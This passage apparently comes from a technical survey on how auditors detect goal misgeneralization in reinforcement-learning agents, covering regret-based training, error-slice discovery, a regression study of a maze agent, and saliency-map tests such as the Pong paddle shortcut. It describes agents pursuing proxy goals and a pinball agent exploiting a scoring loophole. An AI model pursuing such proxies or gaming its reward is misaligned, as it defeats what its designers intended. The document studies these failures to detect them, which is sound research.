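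Longer training also lowers the share of exceptions needed, within limits. With exceptions in 0.1% of Cheese on a Dish levels, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training performed worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with most of the alternative methods described below.

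Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of why the threshold depends on so much. They study an idealized learner that trades a policy's performance against its complexity. Their measure of complexity reflects, roughly, how finely the network's parameters must be tuned to produce the policy. A simple policy that performs worse can win at first, but a more complex and better one overtakes it after about n* episodes, where

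n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

Here δλ is the difference in complexity between the two policies and δG is the difference in their average return. If the simple policy follows the proxy and the complex one pursues the intended goal perfectly, then δG = αs, the training loss from earlier.

With the invented values δλ = 20 and s = 0.5, the better policy overtakes the proxy after about 3,200 episodes when α = 10% and about 43,000 when α = 1%. With a tenth as many exceptions, training must last about 13 times as long, which is consistent with the limited benefit of 1.5 billion steps at very low α. A proxy also takes longer to overtake if it is much simpler than the intended goal or performs less badly on the exceptions.

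The link between this idealized learner and real training is still a conjecture, but Elliott and colleagues observed the predicted stages in a simplified Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. The cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and at a uniformly random position in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top left, passing through the cheese when it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. An agent whose training stopped early would have kept the proxy, even with exceptions in about two-thirds of episodes.

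### Raising the share without naming the proxy

Designers could simply add more exceptions, but only for proxies they have thought of. Regret-based training avoids this requirement. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return the policy gets:

G(π, θ) = max V(·, θ) − V(π, θ).

A second program, the level selector, looks for levels where the current agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is near zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The selector therefore picks levels with the cheese outside the corner, even though nobody programmed it to check for corners.

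The ideal version of this method minimizes the agent's regret on the worst possible distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this rules out goal misgeneralization. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any distribution, including the one in deployment, whatever the value of α. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level, and it covers only levels the selector can choose.

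Real selectors approximate this ideal. The simpler of the two methods tested keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on them and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. With α = 0.1%, a batch of 256 new levels contains an exception about one time in four, but an exception that enters the buffer tends to stay as long as the agent keeps failing on it. The second method also adds edited copies of the levels in the buffer, so one exception can produce many more.

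In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented misgeneralization at α = 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed. Editing combined with exact regret calculations worked in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. The extra sampling roughly doubled the training time.

The selector has to pick levels with high regret, not just low returns. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it pick the levels with the lowest returns in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of its buffer filled with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. The resulting agents failed even on normal levels.

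### Using the selected levels to find candidates

An auditor could use the levels the selector chooses to find candidate proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this use because they already knew the proxies in their environments. The auditor would log the same features in the buffer and in a fresh sample of levels, then look for features that are much more common in the buffer. If the dish and cheese lie apart in 1% of sampled levels but 40% of selected ones, "go to the dish" is a candidate proxy. Long or winding mazes will also be overrepresented because they are hard, so the auditor should watch what the agent does in the selected levels. The auditor should also save the buffer throughout training, because the levels that reveal a proxy drop out once the agent learns to handle them.

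A similar search can be run on a trained agent. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) sampled 10,000 solvable levels to measure robustness, ran the agent ten times on each and picked out the levels where it did worst. They then ran it again on those levels, because some had looked bad only by chance. An auditor could look for what the levels where the agent still does badly have in common.

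### When regret-based selection fails

The selector can't pick exceptions that never arise. In the main experiments, edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but not the cheese, so they could not turn a normal level into an exception. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, the editing method prevented misgeneralization even with α = 0. Someone still had to write an edit that varied the right feature, so an auditor should read the editing rules as carefully as the generator's.

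A selector can also discard exceptions because it estimates regret badly. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return in each level, which is unknown in complex environments (*TRACED*, 2025). One common substitute is the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. Suppose an agent always goes to the dish, so it never eats the cheese when the two are apart. Its highest return on such a level is 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, and the selector discards the level even though its true regret is close to 1. In Keys and Chests, where agents rarely did well on exceptions by luck, the editing method did worse than ordinary training when it used this kind of estimate.

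Rutherford and colleagues found a related problem in simulated robot navigation when they tested two common regret estimates on 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. One estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate, and both were often high for levels the agent had already mastered. They proposed selecting levels by "learnability" instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This produced more robust agents in their tests, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score.

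Learnability could miss a well-established proxy, though. It is highest when the agent's success rate p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1, so an exception on which the agent always follows the proxy scores the same as a level it has mastered. Exceptions would have high learnability only if the agent sometimes succeeded on them.

### What an auditor can infer from α

When α is zero, training contains no evidence against the proxy, so the candidate should stay on the list. It should also stay when α is well below 1%, because agents still learned a proxy at such shares under ordinary training in all three grid worlds. Between 1% and 10%, the experiments gave mixed results. Above 10%, the auditor has some reason to lower a candidate's priority, provided that training was long, the exceptions were varied, and following the proxy in them lost the agent substantial reward. These figures come from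 small games and are not safety limits. If a selector chose the training levels, α should be measured on the levels the agent trained on, not on the generator's output.

The agent's score in training can sometimes rule out that it always pursues the proxy. Suppose exceptions make up 10% of training levels (α = 10%) and an agent that always pursued the proxy would lose 0.9 on each one. Its average loss in training would be 0.09. If the trained agent's average loss is only 0.018, it can be losing 0.9 on at most 2% of levels, or a fifth of the exceptions. Calculating the loss requires knowing the best possible return.

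A positive α also makes a decorrelation test easy, because the sample already contains distinguishing levels. The auditor can run the agent on fresh levels of this kind and look at the results for each type of exception separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some agents that handled most positions still failed on others.

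## What can clusters of errors reveal about a proxy?

An auditor who measures correlations has to think of a feature before logging it. Starting from a model's mistakes avoids this, because mistakes with a common cause often look alike. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes networks trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the networks came to rely on the drain, so they missed collapsed lungs in patients without one. An auditor who gathered those errors could notice the missing drains without having suspected beforehand that drains mattered.

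Most of the evidence on finding proxies by clustering errors comes from image classifiers. The method can be applied to agents with a few changes, but it has a serious weakness, because a well-hidden proxy causes few errors or none.

### Slices and how to find them

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property that a person could describe, such as "collapsed lung, no drain". Slice discovery is the search for slices on which a trained model does badly. Let f be the model, ℓ its loss on an example with input X and label Y, and S a variable that is 1 for members of the slice. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for slices with

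E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + m,

so that the average loss in the slice exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin m. They also want the slice to be as coherent as possible, meaning that its members have something recognizable in common. Without coherence the problem is trivial, since the set of all the model's errors has a very high loss and explains nothing.

Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues, has three steps. It first turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. For photographs it uses CLIP, a network that gives similar embeddings to images and texts with similar meanings.

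The second step sorts the images into groups with a mixture model, which treats each example as a draw from one of several hidden groups. Write z for an image's embedding, y for its true label and ŷ for the classifier's prediction. Domino fits the groups by maximizing

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

where i runs over the images and j over the groups. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. At γ = 0, Domino would group images by appearance alone. Higher values favor groups whose members share a type of error, such as sick patients whom the classifier calls healthy.

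In the last step, Domino describes each group in words. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best match for a group of bird photographs would tend to be "bird".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each consisted of a dataset, a classifier and at least one known slice on which the classifier did badly. Some slices were rare in training, some had many wrong labels, and others broke a correlation that the researchers had put into the data. Domino recovered 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending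 on the type of slice.

The correlation slices most resemble a confounded goal. On these slices in the photographs, a much cruder method beat Domino's mixture model. It sorted the examples by true label and prediction, so all false positives went into one group and all false negatives into another. This likely worked because when a classifier relies on a correlated feature, most of its false positives have that feature. An auditor should try this sorting first because it takes almost no effort.

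Overall, clustering on the trained classifier's own internal activations worked much worse than clustering on embeddings from CLIP or another general-purpose network. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, presumably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it. This is useful for agents, since there may be no equivalent of CLIP for game states.

### When a confound causes no errors

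In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. An agent that heads for that end fails only through falls and collisions, so clustering its failures would reveal nothing about the proxy. Levels with the coin elsewhere would be informative, but there are none, even among held-out levels from the same generator.

The auditor therefore has to collect errors on levels that break the training rules. The auditor can do this without knowing which rule to break, by varying many features at once, each independently of the others, and then looking for what the failures have in common. *FailureAtlas* (2025), a study of text-to-image models, makes a similar case for building new inputs. It criticizes earlier slicing methods for depending on a fixed evaluation set, which covers some cases poorly and makes it hard to isolate the cause of a failure. An environment generator lets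 an auditor build inputs in the same way, but only with features that the generator can vary.

Even when the training data contain exceptions, a large network can memorize them and so make no errors on them. Yu and colleagues search held-out data for this reason, since memorization doesn't help the model there. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on photographs of six kinds of subject, each shown in its typical context, such as birds on grass, about 95% of the time. At its peak training accuracy, an ordinary network was only 0.1 percentage points less accurate on the exceptions than on the typical images.

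Their solution, whose name stands for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice", is to train a second network that relies more heavily on the correlation. They add a large penalty on the size of the network's weights, which forces it to learn a simple rule. If the context is easier to learn than the subject, that rule will probably use the context. To choose the penalty, they train networks with several values and measure how much the probability each network assigns to the correct label varies within each class. Wide variation suggests that the network is confidently right on typical images and confidently wrong on exceptions.

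This raised the accuracy gap in training from 0.1 to 23 percentage points. Yenamandra and colleagues then clustered the images in each class using the weakened network's outputs and CLIP embeddings. They scored each method on the ten images it ranked as most typical of a slice. On average, 62% of these images belonged to the right slice with their method, compared with 27% with Domino. The two methods tied on two simpler datasets, which had only one or two slices to find.

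FACTS still needs some images in which the correlation fails. In the datasets that Yenamandra and colleagues used, the correlation held for 75% to 98% of the relevant images. If it held for all of them, even a network that relied entirely on context would make no errors as a result. The method also assumes that the unwanted feature is easier to learn than the intended one and that no image contains more than one unwanted feature.

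Someone auditing an agent could get a similar effect by saving early copies of it. In the simplified corner maze of Elliott and colleagues, a copy saved while the agent still headed for the corner would fail on many exceptions that the finished agent handles. The auditor could tell from those failures which proxy the agent pursued earlier in training, but not whether the finished agent still partly pursues it.

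### From a cluster to a hypothesis

A cluster of errors is useful only if someone can work out what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning could do this. The researchers trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs, then ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on images of five kinds of object. They used random samples of the network's errors as a baseline. Each student looked at 12 slices and, for each one, described a kind of image on which the network seemed to do badly.

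Johnson and colleagues then checked these hypotheses against other images that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on such images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object overall. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to check. Among these, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot and 35% from the random errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant.

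Three students described each slice. For slices from Domino or PlaneSpot, all three descriptions agreed in only 25% of cases, and all three differed in 30%. Descriptions that fitted the slice well were no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods.

This makes sense given how the methods choose images. Suppose a network misses 20% of giraffes, whether or not they are among trees. If the dataset has 500 photographs of giraffes among trees, the network will miss about 100 of them, more than enough to fill a slice of 20. "Giraffes among trees" would then describe the slice perfectly, even though the trees don't affect the error rate. The same could easily happen with failed episodes in mazes with brick walls.

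An auditor should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and check it on fresh examples. With an environment generator, the auditor can produce new levels that fit the description and similar ones that don't, then compare how often the agent fails on each. For existing data, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, had a language model decide which examples fit a description. They also looked at 20 popular evaluation projects for text and found that people almost always sliced by properties that were already recorded or easy to compute, such as text length, so features that are hard to compute are the most likely to be overlooked.

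Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *CB-SLICE* that when an outside model such as CLIP describes a slice, its description may have little to do with how the classifier made the error. They use classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. They switch each concept on and off to measure how much it affects the label, then cluster the errors using the most influential concepts. This connects the description directly to the classifier's decision, but it requires a network with a layer of named concepts, which the game-playing agents in earlier sections don't have.

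### Newer search methods

Yu and colleagues built coherence directly into the search. They link each example to its nearest neighbors in embedding space, setting qᵢⱼ = 1 if example j is among the nearest neighbors of example i and 0 otherwise. The "manifold compactness" of a slice is the average number of such links that each member has to other members. They then choose weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximize

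Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, λ sets the importance of coherence, and a limit on the sum of the weights keeps the slice small. The examples with the largest weights form the slice.

On 886 of the public test cases from the Domino project, this method did better than Domino for all three types of slice. For correlation slices, 47% of its top ten images were correct, compared with 36% for Domino. Yu and colleagues also ran it on a network that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The network recognized 76% of blond people overall but only 34% of those in the slice the method found, and the sampled images from that slice all showed men. Domino found a slice with similar accuracy, but it was harder to interpret because it mixed men and women.

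The method needs only a loss for each example, so an auditor could apply it to an agent by using the agent's regret in each level as the loss. A compact slice is easier to describe, but the result of Johnson and colleagues also applies here, so the description may still be wrong.

In active slice discovery, a person helps with the search. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, using online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. Their program repeatedly picked a comment, and an annotation showed whether it belonged to the slice. Picking the comments that the program was least sure about worked best. For the slice of comments with the reaction "disagree", the program identified members with 85.8% accuracy after using 250 of the 12,504 available annotations. Slices based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians,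 were easier to learn than slices based on readers' reactions. Because people had already defined the slices, the experiment shows that a person can mark out a suspected slice with few annotations, but not that the method would find an unsuspected one.

A third approach starts with hypotheses about why a model fails. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate reasons why an object detector might fail, based partly on general knowledge and partly on descriptions of the images. They used another model to score how well each object or error fitted each hypothesis, and kept a hypothesis only if errors became more frequent as the fit improved. "A dumpster that looks like a truck" passed this test, while "very distant cars" did not.

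On a new benchmark of 21 kinds of detection error defined by experts, 73% of the method's top ten examples were correct, compared with 63% for the best alternative and 28% for an adapted version of FACTS. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 62%, and those from the images alone scored 21%. The images therefore improved the results, but most of the success came from hypotheses that a language model could guess from a description of the task. An unusual confound in a new environment may be much harder to guess. Testing more than a hundred hypotheses will also produce some false positives, so the results need a correction for multiple testing.

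### Clustering failed episodes

To apply these methods to an agent, the auditor runs it on levels where many features vary independently and groups the episodes where it fails. The auditor records how each episode ended, where the agent went, how directly it got there and what it touched on the way. Level features such as maze size can then help explain the groups.

Some groups of errors will reflect a lack of ability, and others the pursuit of a different goal. The auditor can separate them by rerunning the agent on slightly altered levels. In an invented example, a mouse trained on mazes with the cheese on a dish fails in 300 of 1,000 mazes where the cheese and dish are apart. In 180 of the failures, it runs straight to the dish. In the other 120, mostly in large mazes, it is still wandering when time runs out. The auditor removes the dish from all 300 mazes and reruns them. If the mouse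 now finds the cheese in 170 of the 180 mazes, it was able to reach the cheese before, and the dish drew it away. If it still fails in 110 of the other 120, the problem there is probably navigation.

Failures alone can be misleading because a proxy can also produce successes, as when an agent heads for the dish and eats the cheese on its way. Yenamandra and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, which may get an exception right by memorizing it. It is therefore better to model the outcomes of all episodes in which the two goals call for different behavior, including the successes.

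### The maze agent that sometimes went for the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner instead. The researchers wanted to know whether they could predict which it would do from features of the maze.

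They used only mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. Of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 had one. In the rest, the agent's behavior couldn't distinguish the two goals. They then fitted a logistic regression,

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)),

in which the x's are features of the maze and the b's are coefficients. A negative coefficient means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when the feature is larger, with the other features held fixed. To check the predictions, they repeatedly fitted the model to 80% of the mazes and tested it on the other 20%.

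The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. With three distances as features, the regression was right 82.4% of the time, which removes a bit more than a third of the errors. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner in a straight line, or close to the fork, either in steps or in a straight line. Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent's goal depended on context. The results were mostly similar for more than a dozen other networks, trained with the cheese in different regions.

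Choosing those three features was the difficult part. The team's first regression had a fourth, the straight-line distance from the fork to the top-right region. Its coefficient was positive, which suggested that the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the fork was far from the corner. The team had expected the opposite, since a fork near the corner looks more like the mazes in training. But leaving the feature out made the predictions clearly worse, so they kept it and said they didn't understand it.

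The coefficient's unexpected positive sign turned out to be a statistical artifact. When the team used the feature alone, its coefficient was negative, as expected. In a later analysis that tested 11 features one at a time, this feature predicted the outcome slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". The features were related because the fork, the cheese and the corner form a triangle, so the distances between them constrain one another. When predictors are correlated, a regression can use one to correct for another, and the sign of a coefficient may then be no evidence of what influences the agent.

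The six features that did beat the baseline on their own show the same problem. All six had negative coefficients when used alone.

| Distance from the cheese | Accuracy when used alone | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with the final three |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the top-right region, straight line | 77.5% | +0.28 | not used |
| To the corner square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.52 | −1.41 |
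| To the fork, straight line | 76.1% | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| To the fork, in steps | 75.4% | −1.20 | −0.58 |
| To the top-right region, in steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | not used |
| To the corner square, in steps | 73.2% | +1.14 | not used |

With all six features in the model, two coefficients changed sign and one fell almost to zero. The team kept the three features whose coefficients stayed clearly negative. This lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.4%. Adding back almost any fourth feature raised accuracy again, but the added feature's coefficient often had the wrong sign. Better prediction was therefore poor evidence that a feature influenced the agent.

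Of the final three features, the two distances between the cheese and the fork still overlapped, with a correlation of 0.886. The variance inflation factor, a standard measure of overlap, equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. Both distances scored about 4.65, which corresponds to an R² of about 78%, while the distance from the cheese to the corner scored only 1.05.

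The team also refit the regression on 200 random subsets of the features. The coefficients for the two distances to the fork never changed sign, and the coefficient for the distance to the corner changed sign only a few times. When the team edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the fork to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the agent became less likely to step toward the cheese at the fork. Measuring this one step also ruled out the simpler explanation that a longer path gives the agent more chances to wander off.

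The evidence that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters is weaker. An agent that merely discounted later rewards would be influenced by the number of steps, not by how close the cheese looks on the screen. Mini and colleagues took the distance's apparent effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it. But in a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the distance did not reduce accuracy, and editing mazes to test its effect gave mixed results.

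A success-or-failure outcome can also hide where the agent went when it failed. The regression's outcome variable was only whether the agent reached the cheese, but in some mazes the agent reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions because they expected only two goals. An auditor should record where the agent ended up as well as whether it succeeded.

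With these results, the auditor can replace "go to the top-right corner" on the list of candidate proxies with "go to the cheese if it is close to you or to the corner, and otherwise head toward the top right." The new entry describes the agent better, and the auditor can use it to choose test mazes. Anyone repeating the analysis could avoid much of the trouble with correlated features by choosing mazes in which the distances vary as independently as the geometry allows.

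## Do saliency maps show which feature an agent relies on?

Clustering errors works only if the proxy causes errors, whereas an auditor can compute a saliency map for any decision, right or wrong. The map is an image marking the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, by some measure. If maps of a CoinRun agent highlighted the end wall but not the coin, "move to the wall" would look like a strong candidate for the proxy. Maps have exposed artifacts that nobody suspected, but plausible readings of maps have often failed researchers' tests.

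### How the maps are made

Let f(x) be the output of interest for an image x, such as the score a network gives to the action "jump", and let x_p be one pixel. A gradient map gives each pixel the value

S_p = |∂f(x)/∂x_p|,

which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. A perturbation map measures the effect of a bigger change. The program blurs a small region, or covers an object with the background color, then runs the network again and records how far the output moves.

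Relevance propagation starts from the output and divides it among the pixels. In the version used by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, each unit j in the network passes its relevance R_j down to the units that feed into it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to the activation of unit j, and k runs over all the units that feed into j. A unit that supplied 60% of j's activation gets 60% of j's relevance. Repeating this layer by layer gives a map whose values add up to f(x).

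These methods can rank inputs differently even for a trivial network. Suppose the network outputs 2*a* + 4*b*, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, which gives 10. The gradient is 2 for *a* and 4 for *b*, so it ranks *b* first. Relevance propagation ranks *a* first because *a* contributes 6 of the 10. Perturbation that sets each input to zero in turn also ranks *a* first.

A saliency map made by covering one object at a time can miss confounded features. Suppose a network playing Pong outputs the larger of two signals, one from the ball and one from a paddle that always moves with it. Covering either object doesn't change the output, because the other object's signal remains. The map would therefore highlight neither, although the network needs at least one of them.

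Confounded features can also share the same pixels. In the maze where the goal was a yellow diagonal line, a saliency map that highlighted the line could not show whether the agent sought the color or the shape. A policy of always moving right may not depend on any particular pixels.

### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers trained to recognize objects in photographs, both of which recognized horses well. One was a neural network, and its saliency maps highlighted the horse and rider. The other used an older technique, and its maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier labeled it "horse"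 instead of "car".

Nobody had noticed the tags in this widely used dataset of 9,963 photographs. Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their program computes a relevance map for every image in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps and looks for groups with few links between them. The method also produces a sequence of eigenvalues, and a large gap between neighboring ones suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of maps.

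For the older classifier's horse photographs, the program found four groups. One centered on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two centered on the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

The program also found that the neural network had learned to recognize airplanes by the padding around the photographs. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the photographs' borders, and in airplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

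Clustering saliency maps can reveal a confound even when it causes no errors, as with the older classifier, which labeled the tagged horses correctly. But both artifacts were in predictable places, so the maps for each one looked alike. A coin whose position on the screen changes as the view scrolls would probably be harder to find this way.

The objects a saliency map doesn't highlight can also be informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an agent that scored very highly at a pinball video game, and its maps did not highlight the flippers. The agent had learned to nudge the table to roll the ball back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This was a loophole in the game's scoring, so it was closer to a misspecified reward than to a confounded feature.

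### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's vertical position with a slight delay, so the correlation between the heights of its paddle and the ball is above 0.99. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. Nobody had reported this before, although Pong is one of the most familiar test games in the field.

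Saliency maps of ordinary neural-network agents did not reveal a problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the objects a competent player would watch.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem in a different type of agent. It receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations between them such as distances, and chooses its action with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. They traced the tree's decision in one game position and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers in the game's graphics, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

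Trained agents then played a version of Pong where the opponent was invisible but still active. Scores fell to the level of random play for both the tree-based agents and the ordinary networks. Agents also did badly when the opponent stayed still after returning the ball. The second test matters because in the first, agents see a screen unlike any in training, and that alone might make them fail.

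Removing the opponent from the tree-based agent's inputs and retraining it fixed the problem. The retrained agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent, so the opponent's position was never necessary for playing.

The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, which did affect the agents' decisions. But one would expect the same three bright objects from an agent that follows the ball while watching its opponent and from one that copies its opponent, so the maps did not distinguish between the two.

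Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment. The agent could also be described as wanting to return the ball but using a poor method to locate it. Under both descriptions, if the opponent's paddle stops moving, the agent will line up with the paddle and miss the ball. An auditor can therefore add "stay level with the opponent" to the list without choosing between them.

### Simplified Atari games

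Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to 33 Atari games. They made more than 200 variations by overwriting values in the games' memory. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still. In a variation of Space Invaders, the player's shields move sideways by one to three pixels.

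Most of the changes deliberately make the game easier or keep its difficulty about the same, because an agent that fails at a harder game may simply lack the skill. To check that the changes were easy to handle, the researchers recruited about 130 people online. Each person practiced one game, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games tested. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone played the variation last.

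The neural-network agents usually got worse. The most robust of them, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents with decision trees, like those in the Pong study, lost less than 30% in 9 games.

A lower score, like the drops in reward that Ding and colleagues measured, doesn't show that the agent pursued a different goal. But each variation changes one specific part of a game, so an auditor can use the scores to see which parts matter to the agent. Watching the agent play the variations where it fails may then show whether it is competently doing something else. Blüml and colleagues argue that changing the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly in a neural network, because saliency maps show which regions are important but not how the agent uses them.

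### Testing what people read into maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how other researchers had used saliency maps of game-playing agents. They found 11 papers that made a total of 46 claims based on these maps. In 40 of the claims, the researchers went beyond saying where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behavior. Only 3 of the 46 claims came with further experiments.

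Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit directly. Moving an enemy this way produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring part of the screen to make a perturbation map produces an image that the game would never draw.

They began with Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps often light up around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. They tested this by moving the bricks sideways, which should move the bright area along with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The bright area therefore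 depended on the tunnel's location. The agent may still have aimed at tunnels in some places, much as the maze agent went for the cheese only when the cheese was in certain positions.

The next test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. One explanation was that the agent had memorized a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the displayed score: resetting it at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed and making it count down. The agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so the display mattered. But the amount of reward lost varied between the four changes, while the brightness of the display stayed almost the same. Across the tests, correlations between the change in brightness and the change in reward were only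 0.04 to 0.27.

Observers of the same game also thought enemies became brighter as they approached the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers themselves moved the enemies, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04. The impression was mostly wrong, and logging a single game was enough to cast doubt on it.

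These tests covered one training algorithm and two games, so they can't show how often interpretations of saliency maps are wrong in general. Atrey and colleagues wrote each explanation in three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behavior should result. An auditor who does the same will know what to change in the game and what to look for afterward.

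### Maps of networks with planted artifacts

Nobody knows in advance which feature a real agent relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, got around this by planting artifacts in the training images of classifiers. The classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The artifact was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always accompanied one class.

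The researchers verified that the networks had learned to use the artifact by adding it to images that a network had put in other classes and measuring how often the network switched to the artifact's class. They counted a network as relying on the artifact if it switched more than 85% of the time. "Clean" networks switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact.

They then compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for gradient maps and the planted tag:

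| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network on tagged images, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relying network and clean network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

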